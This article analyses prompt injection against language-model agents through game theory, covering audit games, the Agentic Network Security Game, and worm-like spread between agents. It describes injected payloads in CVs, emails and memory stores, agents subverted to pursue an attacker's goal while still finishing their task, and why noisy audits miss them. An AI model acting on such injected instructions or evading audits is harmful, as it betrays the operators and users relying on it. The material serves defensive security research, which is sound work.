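# Game-theoretic models of attack and defence when a language-model agent can be prompt-injected

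## Prompt injection and the elements of a security game

In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that software passes to a large language model (LLM), and the model acts on them. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what another party decides, and security researchers have long used it to model conflicts between network attackers and defenders. Some recent versions of these games include LLM agents. These agents fit poorly into a theory that gives every player fixed aims, because an outsider can change an agent's aims by changing what it reads.

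### How an agent works

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. In an agent that screens job applications, for example, the developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a recruiter supplies the task of scoring CVs against the requirements of a post. The model produces a tool call, which names a tool and its parameters, in this case to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the tool output, which is the text of the CV. The model uses that text to produce its next step, which might be to open another file or enter a score in a database. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break this loop into six steps, though some agents omit two of them, a lookup in a document store and written reasoning.

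At each step the model works from its context, which is one long text. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the program that runs the agent assembles this text from the user's prompts, the history of the exchange, and earlier tool calls and their outputs. Wang and colleagues count the system prompt and the user's prompt as trusted and tool output as untrusted, since the agent does not control the environment that produced it. But the model receives trusted and untrusted pieces in the same text. Separators and role labels mark the boundaries between them, and the model processes those markers as more text.

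In SQL injection, a similar fault in older software, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterised queries stop this because the database engine then never interprets the contents of the field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. He prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy", a component with privileges that a less privileged party can trick it into using on that party's behalf.

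Measurements inside models support this account. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes to measure which speaker a model internally attributes a passage to. Injected text occupied the same region of the model's representations as the trusted role it imitated, regardless of how the text was labelled. Planting forged reasoning in user prompts and tool outputs raised the attack success rate against leading models from near zero to 60%, and the degree of role confusion predicted success before the model had generated anything. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes current delimiters and labels as good practice that falls short of a hard boundary. It lists proposals for a firmer one as research directions, including typed regions of context and external policy engines that decide which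 content may authorise an action.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Suppose an applicant adds a line to a CV, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the screening agent to recommend an interview. When the agent opens the file, the line enters its context along with the work history, and the applicant gets the interview without ever accessing the recruiter's system. David C uses this harmless example of indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content an agent will read, such as an email or web page, so that the agent acts on them. The text that carries the instructions is called the payload.

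Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion tools. An attacker can plant malicious instructions in a web page and wait for the agent to retrieve it, email the instructions to the agent, or trick users into pasting them in. The paper also describes how an assistant able to read and send email could pass the instructions on to other people's assistants, like a computer worm.

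In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the application's own input box. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* gives the example of someone ordering a chatbot to reveal its hidden rules. The security researcher Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection", objected in a March 2024 post to people using the term interchangeably with "jailbreaking" (Willison (2024)). In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's and MITRE's, still class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing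 security teams real risks*.

The narrower usage is better for a game because it distinguishes the parties. A jailbreaker is a user working against the model developer's rules. Indirect injection involves an outsider, a user who wants an honest result, and usually an operator who runs the agent and wants the same thing. Both can share the role of defender, and the outsider's potential gain depends on the tools and permissions the user and operator have given the agent.

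### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game has players, each with a set of possible actions. A strategy, or policy, is a rule for what a player does in every situation it can observe. A strategy is pure if the player always takes the same action in a given situation, and mixed if the player chooses among actions with set probabilities. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which need not be true in a general-sum game.

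The modeller must also specify what each player knows and who moves when. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) distinguishes two standard cases. When the players choose without seeing each other's choice, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, possibly randomised, that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. A defender who deploys a known configuration that attackers can study is the first mover in a Stackelberg game.

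Cryptographers use the term "security game" differently from game theorists, who study what a defender should do when the attacker is also making choices. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), which follows the cryptographic usage, a challenger uses a random bit to decide whether to give the model a clean document or one to which an adversary has added a request for a random marker string. If the marker appears in the model's answer, this counts as a violation. The defence is fixed throughout, neither side weighs costs, and the result is a violation rate.

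Most published figures on prompt injection are rates of the first kind. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs, or of attempts, in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The choice of denominator matters because an attack that works on 5% of independent attempts will work at least once in twenty attempts about 64% of the time. The ASR also depends on which attacker the testers assumed. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence or to the agent's behaviour, so it comes closer to a best response than any fixed list of payloads can. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to find payloads, while existing defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates. A low ASR under those conditions measures the defence against only one strategy, which is probably not the attacker's best.

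### An audit game

This example game uses invented payoffs. An agent processes one document. The attacker decides whether to put an injection in it, and the defender decides whether to audit the agent's run. Neither sees the other's choice. An audit lowers the defender's payoff by 1 and always catches an injection in time to prevent the harm. A missed injection gives the attacker +4 and the defender −10. A caught one gives the attacker −2, for wasted effort and exposure, and the defender −1, for the audit. An attacker who does not inject gets 0.

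| | Attacker injects | Attacker does not inject |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender audits** | Defender −1, attacker −2 | Defender −1, attacker 0 |
| **Defender does not audit** | Defender −10, attacker +4 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable, so any equilibrium must be mixed. If the defender always audits, the attacker does best not to inject. If the attacker never injects, auditing is wasted effort and the defender does best to stop. Without audits, the attacker does better to inject, which gives the defender a reason to audit again.

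Let *p* be the probability of an audit. Injecting then brings the attacker, on average,

−2*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 6*p*,

against 0 for not injecting. If the first number were larger, the attacker would always inject, and if it were smaller, never. The attacker will randomise only when the two are equal, which requires 4 − 6*p* = 0, so *p* = 2/3.

Let *q* be the probability of an injection. The defender loses 1 by auditing, whether or not there is an injection, and loses 10*q* on average by not auditing. The defender will randomise only when these losses are equal, so 10*q* = 1 and *q* = 1/10.

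In equilibrium, the defender audits two documents in three and the attacker injects into one in ten. The attacker's average payoff is 0 and the defender's is −1. One injection in three gets past the defender, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 33% per attempt, but only one document in thirty carries an undetected injection.

The audit rate depends on the attacker's payoffs, and the injection rate depends on the defender's. If *G* is the attacker's gain from a missed injection and *L* is the loss from a caught one, the audit rate is *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *C* is the cost of an audit and *D* is the damage from a missed injection, the injection rate is *C*/*D*. Doubling the damage to 20 therefore leaves the audit rate unchanged and halves the injection rate. This is because each side randomises at the rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from switching. If the defender audited more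 than 2/3 of the time, the attacker would stop injecting and the audits would be pointless, and if it audited less often, the attacker would inject every time.

This is a problem for a real operator, who has to guess the number that sets the audit rate. The attacker's loss from being caught, *L*, may also be small. Greshake and colleagues noted that these attacks take less skill and cost less to run than most attacks on machine learning, and someone who leaves a payload on an anonymous web page risks little. As *L* approaches zero, the audit rate in the formula approaches 1, so an operator with no other defence would have to check every time.

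Real players seldom play an exact equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far they are from one. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) defines it as the most that either player could gain by deviating from a given pair of strategies, so it is zero at an equilibrium. Suppose the defender audits only half the time while the attacker still injects into one document in ten. Each injection is now worth 1 to the attacker on average, so the attacker earns 0.1 per document and could earn 1 by always injecting. The defender cannot improve, since at that injection rate auditing and not auditing give it the same expected payoff. Exploitability is therefore the attacker's possible gain of 0.9.

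The outcome changes if the defender first announces an audit rate and keeps to it, and the attacker then chooses whether to attack. At a rate slightly above 2/3, the attacker does not attack, and the defender loses about 0.67 per document instead of 1. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Committing first helps here because the attacker sees the rate but not whether a particular document will be audited. A defender who commits to a fixed filter may do worse by moving first, because attackers can probe the filter until something passes.

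Zhu and Rass (2018), in *Game Theory Meets Network Security*, describe security in these terms, as the point where an attacker does worse by attacking a system than by leaving it alone. The committed defender has reached that point even though injection is still possible. Reducing the agent's privileges makes the point easier to reach. David C endorses a rule that an LLM processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Suppose this halves the damage to 5 and the attacker's gain to 2. The audit rate needed to deter the attacker then falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which raises the committed defender's payoff. Without commitment, the defender's equilibrium payoff stays at −1, because the attacker responds to the smaller damage by injecting twice as often.

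The game being general-sum also matters. A zero-sum version would keep the defender's payoffs and give the attacker their exact opposites, so the attacker would earn 1 from every audit, even of a clean document. Injecting would then never do worse than holding back, and the defender would have to audit everything. But this version misrepresents the attacker, who gains nothing from the defender's audit fees.

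### Contests that last, and what compromise used to mean

The audit game ends after one document, but real intrusions go on for weeks, and earlier actions determine what is possible later. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, is played over many steps in which actions change a shared state. Zhu writes the next state as a function of the current state, all players' actions, their private characteristics and random noise. The state might record whether a payload is still in an agent's memory. Under partial observability, each player sees only noisy or incomplete signals of the state, so a strategy must specify what to do after each possible history of signals, and the number of possible strategies becomes enormous.

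Researchers studied hidden control in network games before anyone added agents to them. In FlipIt, introduced by Marten van Dijk and colleagues, two players compete for one resource and neither sees the other's moves as they happen. *QFlip* (2019) classes it as a non-zero-sum game. Under the rules in *BG-FlipIn* (2025), one side or the other always holds the whole resource, and a player learns who holds it only by making a move. The players decide only when and how often to move. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) extends the idea from one node to several. A node, or host, is a machine or agent in a network that the attacker tries to take over.

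Later simulators modelled much more of the network but kept the same idea of capture. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) gives every device a configuration (its operating system, applications and accounts) and a separate compromise state. The compromise state is a string of yes-or-no entries that typically records which attack got in and whether it gained ordinary user access or root access (full administrative control). An attack is a chain of exploits drawn from the US government's vulnerability database. Each exploit works only on certain configurations, takes a certain time and succeeds with a certain probability. If it succeeds, the relevant entries switch to yes. The attacker sees the compromise state, while the defender sees the configurations and must spend effort on detection to learn the compromise state. The defender also earns value from the work the devices complete, so it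 loses some of that value when a reset takes a clean machine offline.

An injected agent does not fit this picture well. Nobody has broken into the machine or stolen a password. The agent may enter every score in the recruiter's database correctly and also follow an attacker's instructions during the same run. Lanier and colleagues call this goal subversion, a compromise in which the agent pursues an attacker's goal, possibly while still finishing its legitimate task. FlipIt's rule that control is never partial fails here, and defenders cannot rely on stopped work to reveal a compromise.

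### Where the agent stands in the game

An LLM agent can be a contested host, which the attacker and defender compete to control. In this role it has no payoffs of its own. It is part of the game's state, and an injection is an attacker's move that changes that state. The Agentic Network Security Game of Lanier and colleagues models a whole network of such hosts. This role is the easiest to fit into game theory because the two players' aims stay the same, however often control of the agents changes.

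An agent can also be the defender, reading alerts or another agent's tool outputs and deciding what to block. Because it has to read suspicious material to judge it, an attacker can target the defender with an injection as well as the agent it protects. A successful injection changes the defender's strategy by making it follow the attacker's instructions, which violates the assumption in equilibrium analysis that each player keeps choosing in its own interest.

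When the agent is the attacker, the defender writes the payload. The agent reads files, pages and server responses from the system it is breaking into, and the system's owner controls what they contain. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues sorted, two had a hacking agent as the victim.

In the remaining role, the language model is a player that reasons about its opponent. Zhu proposes versions of the Nash and Stackelberg games in which a language model does the reasoning that classical theory assigns to a perfectly rational player. An injection can manipulate such a player without giving it any instruction, by corrupting its beliefs about the game. Suppose the defender in the audit game is such a model, and a planted document persuades it that a caught attacker loses 8 instead of 2. The model correctly computes the equilibrium for the false payoff and lowers its audit rate from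 2/3 to 1/3. Because a caught attacker still loses only 2, the attacker then gains 2 on average from each injection.

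## A network whose hosts are language-model agents

Lanier and colleagues built the Agentic Network Security Game (ANSG) by altering CyGym so that the hosts are LLM agents and compromising a host means subverting its goal instead of gaining access to a machine. This changes what each player can see, what a repair does and how the two sides' payoffs relate.

### Compromise as access

Lanier and Vorobeychik demonstrated CyGym on a model of Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has broken into critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021. The simulated network starts with ten devices. The simulator marks a random 40% of the active ones as compromised and gives the attacker five machines that it owns permanently. At each of thirty steps, both players choose a move at the same time, and the simulator carries out the attacker's move first. The attacker earns 1 per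 step for every device it holds, and the defender loses the same amount. The defender also earns 1 for each job the devices finish, but its own moves reduce its reward.

Defence in this game can easily leave the defender worse off than no defence. Lanier and Vorobeychik compared their equilibrium defence with a routine schedule of a scan every seven days and a full reset every thirty. Against the equilibrium attacker, the schedule held the attacker's payoff to 840, compared with 1,328 under the equilibrium defence. But the defender's payoff was −442 under the schedule, about −15 in equilibrium and −38 with no defence. The schedule probably did worse because resets discard finished work and take machines offline. The equilibrium defender also scanned less often when the work was worth more, and it stopped defending when defensive moves reduced its payoff by enough.

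CyGym's defender can upgrade a device's software to remove the flaw that let an intruder in. ANSG's defender has no equivalent move, which seems right for agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of security failures in academic trading schemes that use language models, compares computer worms with agent worms, which are injections that copy themselves from agent to agent. According to the study, an agent worm exploits instruction following, the feature that makes agents useful, so no patch removes the vulnerability.

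### The rules of ANSG

The game takes place on a directed communication graph. Each node is an agent, and the links show which agents receive output from which others. Each node has a context age and a behavioural mode, which is either benign or malicious. The agents process the defender's workloads by calling tools.

To inject a payload, the attacker picks a target, a goal and a channel. Goals come in ranks. A more valuable goal pays the attacker more, but an audit is also more likely to reveal it. The channel determines what happens to the legitimate work. In the one Lanier and colleagues call indirect prompt injection, the attacker's goal sits alongside the agent's task, which the agent completes as normal. The only sign is a trace whose strength depends on the goal's rank. In the other, malicious tool triggering, the attacker redirects a tool call that the agent was going to make anyway.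 The defender loses the output of that call, so the damage is greater and so is the chance of detection. (Both channels count as indirect prompt injection in the broader sense, since both work through content the agent reads.)

The table lists every move beside its nearest relative in CyGym, with the payoff that CyGym attaches to it. The pairing is approximate.

| Move in ANSG | Effect | Nearest move in CyGym, with payoff |
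|---|---|---|
| Attacker injects | Can turn the target malicious | Attack: +1 per device taken, +10 through a domain controller |
| Attacker probes | Estimates which agents it took earlier are still malicious | Probe: +0.10 per new device found |
| Defender audits | Gives a noisy signal about one agent | Scan: −0.50 |
| Defender reprompts | A "soft intervention" | None |
| Defender resets | Makes the agent benign and erases its context history, at a cost | Clean: +0.30 if the device was compromised, −0.01 if not |
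| Defender isolates | Cuts the agent's links and stops spread through them | Block: −0.50 |

A malicious agent can also infect the agents downstream by putting payloads into its output. The attacker may therefore reach a well-guarded agent by injecting a poorly guarded one that writes to it.

Reprompting is the only move with no counterpart in an ordinary network. Lanier and colleagues do not describe it further, but presumably the defender restates the agent's task and hopes that this outweighs the payload. The agent would keep its context, including the payload. A reset erases the agent's record of what it has read and done, even if it is halfway through a long job. Isolation preserves that record but presumably blocks useful messages along with harmful ones.

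The specification defines context age but gives no rule that uses it, so its role is unclear. It might measure how much work a reset would destroy. It might also measure exposure, since an agent that has read more has had more chances to read a payload and may still have one in its context. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a way of managing agents' memory, treats persistence as a critical aspect of indirect injection. The defender should hesitate to reset old agents if age measures accumulated work, but should reset them first if it measures exposure.

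### What each player can see

An intruder with full control of a server can usually check whether it still has that control, as CyGym's attacker can. In ANSG, the attacker has only left text where an agent would read it, and it isn't notified if the defender later resets the agent. A reset agent behaves like one that was never injected, so the attacker has to probe agents to find out which are still compromised.

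Suppose the defender resets each malicious agent with probability 0.2 in every step. An agent that the attacker took over three steps ago is then still malicious with probability 0.8³, or about one half. After seven steps, the probability is about one fifth. If each player gets one move per step, as in CyGym, the attacker gives up an injection each time it probes. An attacker that never probes will waste injections on agents it already controls and rely on others it has lost. Resets therefore help the defender by making the attacker's knowledge out of date, an advantage they don't provide in CyGym.

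Since a subverted agent may still finish its work, the defender has to rely on audits, which return only a noisy signal. Say that one agent in ten is malicious, and that an audit flags half of the malicious agents and 5% of the benign ones. Auditing a hundred agents then produces on average 5 correct flags and 4.5 false ones. A defender who reset every flagged agent would be erasing a clean agent's context almost half the time, and would still miss half of the malicious agents. (These numbers are invented. ANSG's error rates are unpublished.)

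Lanier and Vorobeychik criticised earlier security games for giving the defender a "detect" move with a fixed chance of success. Such a move leaves out the attacker's choice between aggression and stealth, and the defender's choice between catching more attacks and disrupting less honest work. In CyGym, the defender instead trains an anomaly detector on normal network traffic and can adjust its sensitivity. The attacker's moves generate traffic that the detector may flag. ANSG keeps the attacker's trade-off, because more valuable goals are easier to detect, but it seems to drop the defender's, because its specification has no sensitivity setting.

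### Why one side's loss is not the other's gain

CyGym is general-sum only because of the jobs and the costs of moves. For each compromised device, the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains. Lanier and colleagues remove this equality in ANSG, where the attacker gains the value of the subverted goals that its agents carry out, and the defender loses the value of the workloads that these goals corrupt. Each goal has a separate value factor for each player.

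In real injections, the attacker's gain also differs from the defender's loss. An attacker who gets a recruiter's agent to recommend one unqualified applicant gains an interview, while the employer may lose a good hire and have to recheck every score the agent has produced. A stolen customer list might sell for little but cost its owner a great deal. This difference matters because the attacker picks goals by their value to itself, and these may not be the ones the defender most fears.

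### Audits that miss

The audit game described earlier assumed that an audit always catches an injection, but ANSG's audits can miss one. Extending the small game illustrates the difference this makes, though the extension uses none of ANSG's numbers. Let an audit catch an injection with probability *d*, and assume no false alarms. The payoffs are unchanged: an audit lowers the defender's payoff by 1, a missed injection gives the attacker +4 and lowers the defender's payoff by 10, and a caught injection gives the attacker −2.

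If the defender audits with probability *p*, it catches an injection with probability *pd*. Injecting is then worth

4(1 − *pd*) − 2*pd* = 4 − 6*pd*

to the attacker, and holding back is worth 0. The attacker is indifferent when *p* = 2/(3*d*).

If the attacker injects with probability *q*, the defender loses 10*q* on average without an audit. With an audit, it loses 1 for the audit and an average of 10*q*(1 − *d*) for the injections the audit misses. The two losses are equal when 10*qd* = 1, so *q* = 1/(10*d*).

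The audit rate cannot exceed 1, so this solution needs *d* to be at least 2/3. If *d* is lower, the attacker always injects, because it gains from injecting even when the defender audits every document. The defender still audits every document if *d* is above 1/10, because each audit prevents more damage than it costs.

| Chance that an audit catches an injection (*d*) | Audit rate | Injection rate | Defender's average payoff | Attacker's average payoff |
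|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.13 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −1.43 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | −5.00 | +0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −6.00 | +1.00 |

The defender's payoff declines slowly as audit quality falls, then drops at 2/3. Above that point, audits work mainly by deterring the attacker, and the defender can make up for a weaker audit by auditing more often. Below it, audits still stop some injections but no longer deter the attacker.

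The threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the attacker's gain and *L* is the loss from being caught. The same ratio set the audit rate when audits were perfect. If *L* falls from 2 to 0.5, audits have to catch 89% of injections.

Cutting the agent's privileges did not change the defender's equilibrium payoff when audits were perfect, but it can raise that payoff considerably when audits are imperfect. Suppose *d* is 0.6 and tighter permissions halve the attacker's gain to 2 and the damage to 5. The threshold falls to 1/2, which *d* now exceeds. In equilibrium the defender audits 83% of documents, the attacker injects into a third of them, and the defender's average payoff rises from −5 to −1.67.

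### Quiet goals and loud ones

ANSG's attacker also chooses what to attempt. Suppose it can pursue either of two goals in the audit game. The quiet goal is worth 4, and an audit catches it half the time. The loud goal is worth 8, and an audit catches it nine times in ten. Being caught costs the attacker 2 in both cases. At an audit rate of *p*, the goals are worth

quiet: 4(1 − 0.5*p*) − 2(0.5*p*) = 4 − 3*p*

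loud: 8(1 − 0.9*p*) − 2(0.9*p*) = 8 − 9*p*

The two goals are each worth 2 to the attacker at an audit rate of *p* = 2/3. Below that rate the attacker prefers the loud goal, and above it the quiet one. The loud goal is worth nothing to the attacker once the audit rate reaches 8/9. The quiet goal is still worth 1 when the defender audits everything, so no amount of auditing will stop this attacker.

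More auditing can leave the defender worse off. Suppose the defender loses 10 for each missed injection, whichever goal it serves, and announces its audit rate in advance. At an audit rate just below 2/3, the attacker pursues the loud goal, audits catch about 60% of injections, and the defender loses about 4.67 per document, including the loss from auditing itself. If the defender audits everything, the attacker switches to the quiet goal, half of the injections succeed, and the defender loses 6. The defender does better to keep its audit rate just below the level at which the attacker switches.

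This conclusion depends on the defender's losses. If they match the attacker's gains, the defender loses 8 for a missed loud goal and 4 for a missed quiet one. Full auditing is then best, with a total loss of 3 per document, compared with about 3.87 at an audit rate just below 2/3. A defender who knew everything about the attacker's options but misjudged its own losses could therefore choose the wrong policy. ANSG allows for both cases because it values the attacker's gains and the defender's losses separately, which a zero-sum model does not.

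The example also assumes that the defender can commit. If neither side sees the other's choice, the defender audits everything, because the attacker is certain to inject and auditing always reduces the defender's total loss. The attacker pursues the quiet goal. If either goal causes damage of 10, the defender again loses 6.

### What the published game leaves out

The published specification of ANSG does not settle which of these situations its defender is in. Lanier and colleagues name no language model and give no probability that an injection succeeds or spreads. They also give no error rate for audits and do not specify the size of the penalty for any move, though they do state that a reset carries one. They do not describe the equilibrium strategies, so readers cannot tell how often the equilibrium defender audits, when it prefers reprompting to a reset, or which channel the attacker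 favours. For CyGym, by contrast, Lanier and Vorobeychik printed the payoffs and network settings and linked to the code.

The simulator almost certainly draws outcomes from set probabilities instead of running real agents, though the paper does not state this outright. An agent's condition consists of a mode and an age, and an injection is a choice of target, rank and channel, with no text. An audit returns a signal whose strength depends on the goal's value. A simulator can generate all of this without a language model, and it must do so many times because each entry in the payoff table requires repeated runs of the whole game.

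Lanier and colleagues built ANSG to test a method of finding equilibria with little computation, so the missing values matter less for their purpose. Their numerical results measure how close the computed strategies come to an equilibrium of the simulated game. These results do not show how often a real agent obeys a payload, and they do not support auditing or resetting at any particular rate. Someone defending real agents can still use the game's rules, provided that the rules describe real agents correctly.

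### Does injection spread from agent to agent?

The rule that malicious agents infect others downstream has the most experimental support. Greshake and colleagues described the possibility in 2023, and two groups built examples in 2024. *Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, presents an injection that enters a multi-agent system through a contaminated external document and copies itself from agent to agent. It carries a shared note that collects information along the way, so data from one agent can reach another that can send it outside the system. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm. Its payload arrives in an email, and according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, each assistant that processes the email leaks data and forwards the payload to the next.

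These attacks match ANSG's spread rule but only partly match its idea of goal subversion. Lee and Tiwari's payload makes agents abandon their roles and repeat the attacker's instructions, so the legitimate work stops. A defender would notice this much sooner than a payload that lets the work continue. Showing that the disruptive payload spreads therefore does not establish that a stealthier one would spread as well.

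Later work moved to full agent platforms. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-propagating attack on five language models in an isolated testbed and concluded that current agent ecosystems have the architecture such an attack needs. It also predicts slower spread in real deployments, with less success at each hop. Real channels carry other messages, which make a payload less prominent in an agent's context. Some operators require approval before commands run or restrict which files an agent can write, and some platforms shorten or filter messages. But the attack prompts in the tests followed fixed templates, and an attacker who revised them after each failure might do better.

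A spread probability for a game like ANSG would have to come from measurements of this kind, and it would depend heavily on who reads whom. A simple epidemic model illustrates why. Suppose that in each step a malicious agent infects each agent that reads its output with probability *β*, and the defender cleans each malicious agent with probability *δ*. A small outbreak grows if

*βλ* > *δ*,

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which others. It measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. For five agents that all read each other, *λ* is 4. For a hub that exchanges messages with four other agents, it is 2. For a one-way chain it is 0. If *β* is 0.2, the defender has to clean each malicious agent with a probability above 0.8 per step to contain an outbreak in the fully connected group, and above 0.4 in the hub layout. In the chain,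 any regular cleaning ends the outbreak eventually. The payload may still get to the last agent first, and if that agent is the one that can send email, a single visit may be enough.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a spread model to recorded runs of multi-agent frameworks in these same three layouts, with five agents, five rounds of interaction and twenty trials per layout. ANSG lacks this sort of calibration. However, the payload in those runs was a random codeword unrelated to the task. An agent has no particular reason to refuse that, so the fitted rates may be a poor guide to how payloads that ask for something harmful would spread.

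*Contagion Networks* (2026) found that layout similarly affects how agents that evaluate text influence each other's preferences. Among three agents from one model family, influence stayed suppressed in a chain and cascaded when all three were connected to one another. This agrees with the epidemic model's prediction, but the evidence is weak because the shifts were small and the estimates rest on two to four runs. It also concerns preferences rather than injected instructions.

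CyGym generates networks with a few highly connected hubs and many devices with few links. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* notes that in such scale-free networks the epidemic threshold falls toward zero, and that defences lower the success rate per hop without bringing it to zero. Together, these would make large agent networks nearly impossible to defend by cleaning alone if infection could travel both ways along a link, as the classic form of the threshold result assumes. But the links in CyGym and ANSG have a direction, and if they form no loops, *λ* is 0 however many hubs there are.

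Isolation could therefore be a stronger move than it looks, because a defender can keep an outbreak from sustaining itself by cutting the few links that close a loop, without erasing any agent's context or identifying the malicious agents. Shared memory makes this harder. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes long-lived stores that agents read across sessions, and reports four software releases that write to such stores without validating the content. An agent that writes to a store is linked to any agent that reads from it, even if they never exchange a message, and a graph that records only messages would omit that link.

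Attackers can also use language models to spread a worm through conventional software exploits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises experiments with a worm that used a language model to write a new exploit for each machine it met. The researchers ran it fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 hosts that they had deliberately made vulnerable. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and copied itself to 20.4. The hosts were ordinary Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices, and patching, revoking credentials and segmenting the network would still block the worm's paths. CyGym describes this attack better than ANSG does, although here the attacker uses the language model. A company that runs agents on ordinary servers has to defend against both such worms and prompt injection.

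### Benign, malicious and in between

The two-valued mode is the most doubtful of ANSG's assumptions. It keeps the state simple, which makes it easier to run a game thousands of times, and the epidemic model above also sorts agents into infected and uninfected. But some of ANSG's rules depend on more than a mode and an age. Payoffs and audit signals depend on the value of the subverted goal, so the simulator has to record which goal each malicious agent is pursuing. The specification does not list this among a node's attributes.

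A single malicious mode also treats all agents as equally easy to compromise. Like CyGym's devices, agents differ in configuration, including the underlying model, the system prompt, the tools and the approvals the operator requires. *AgentWorm* cites these differences as a reason a single version of a payload would reach only some agents. If the differences are large, a defender could slow an outbreak by running different models at neighbouring nodes, but ANSG as published cannot represent that decision.

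The harder problem is an agent that carries a payload without acting on it, for example in a memory file that it may not open until next week. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) warns that infected prompts can persist across sessions, which makes them harder to detect and remove. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a defence against payloads that re-enter an agent later. In ANSG, an agent with a dormant payload would have to count as benign, and an audit of its behaviour would find nothing wrong.

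This affects the reset in particular. In CyGym, a reset returns a device to a saved checkpoint, and Lanier and Vorobeychik point out that the checkpoint may contain malware. ANSG's reset always restores benign behaviour, which is reasonable if everything harmful was in the agent's context. If the payload is also in a memory file, or in an email that the agent will read again, the agent may soon be malicious again and the defender will have gained little from the reset.

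Harm can also reach agents that never receive a payload. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* calls this propagation without compromise and finds it in markets. Something similar could happen in the recruitment example if an injected agent gives an applicant a false score and an honest agent downstream uses that score to arrange an interview. Resetting the honest agent would not help. The set of agents may also change during play. *When Child Inherits* (2026) assumes a successful injection and studies how it spreads through networks where agents create subagents. A subagent that starts with its parent's context could be malicious from its first step. CyGym adds and removes devices during the game, but the ANSG specification has no rule for this.

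A third mode for dormant payloads would address some of this. A reset that cleared the context but not the memory would change an agent from malicious to dormant, and the defender would need another action, such as inspecting stored files, to make it benign. For ten agents, this raises the number of combinations of modes from 1,024 to 59,049. The methods that solve such games sample play without listing every state, so they could probably handle the larger game. Estimating realistic probabilities of a payload going dormant and becoming active again would be harder.

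## Computing an equilibrium for the network of agents

The audit game took a few lines of algebra to solve because it has four outcomes with known payoffs. But a strategy in ANSG is a complete policy, such as a trained neural network, so there are far too many strategies to list, and no formula gives the payoffs for a pair of them. Researchers have to run the simulator with both policies and record what each side earns. Noisy audits and other random events make the results vary between runs, so a few runs can only estimate the true payoff, which is the average over all possible runs.

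Lanier and colleagues therefore solve the game for a small set of policies and enlarge the set step by step. Running the simulator takes most of the time, and their method is designed to reduce it.

### Growing a pool of policies

The general procedure is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An "oracle" here is a routine that returns a best response. PSRO keeps a pool of policies for each side and works as follows:

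1. Simulate every pairing of a defender policy with an attacker policy. Enter the average payoffs in a matrix with one row per defender policy and one column per attacker policy.
2. Treat the matrix as a small game and compute its equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture over its own pool.
3. For each side, train a new policy against the opponent's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the pools and start again. Stop when neither new policy earns more than the mixture its side already has.

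Step 3 is an ordinary training problem. While the opponent's mixture stays fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning method (one that improves a policy by trial and error) will work.

PSRO extends an older method called double oracle, which adds exact best responses. In the audit game, suppose the pools start with a defender who never audits and an attacker who never injects. The attacker's best response is to inject, for a payoff of 4 instead of 0, while the defender has nothing better to add. In the enlarged game the attacker always injects, so the defender's best response is to audit and lose 1 instead of 10. Both pools now contain both options, so the equilibrium is the one found earlier, and neither side can improve on it.

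In that example, the pools ended up with every strategy. Lanctot and colleagues point out that this can also happen in larger games, and rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, but they cite evidence that equilibria in many games need fewer strategies.

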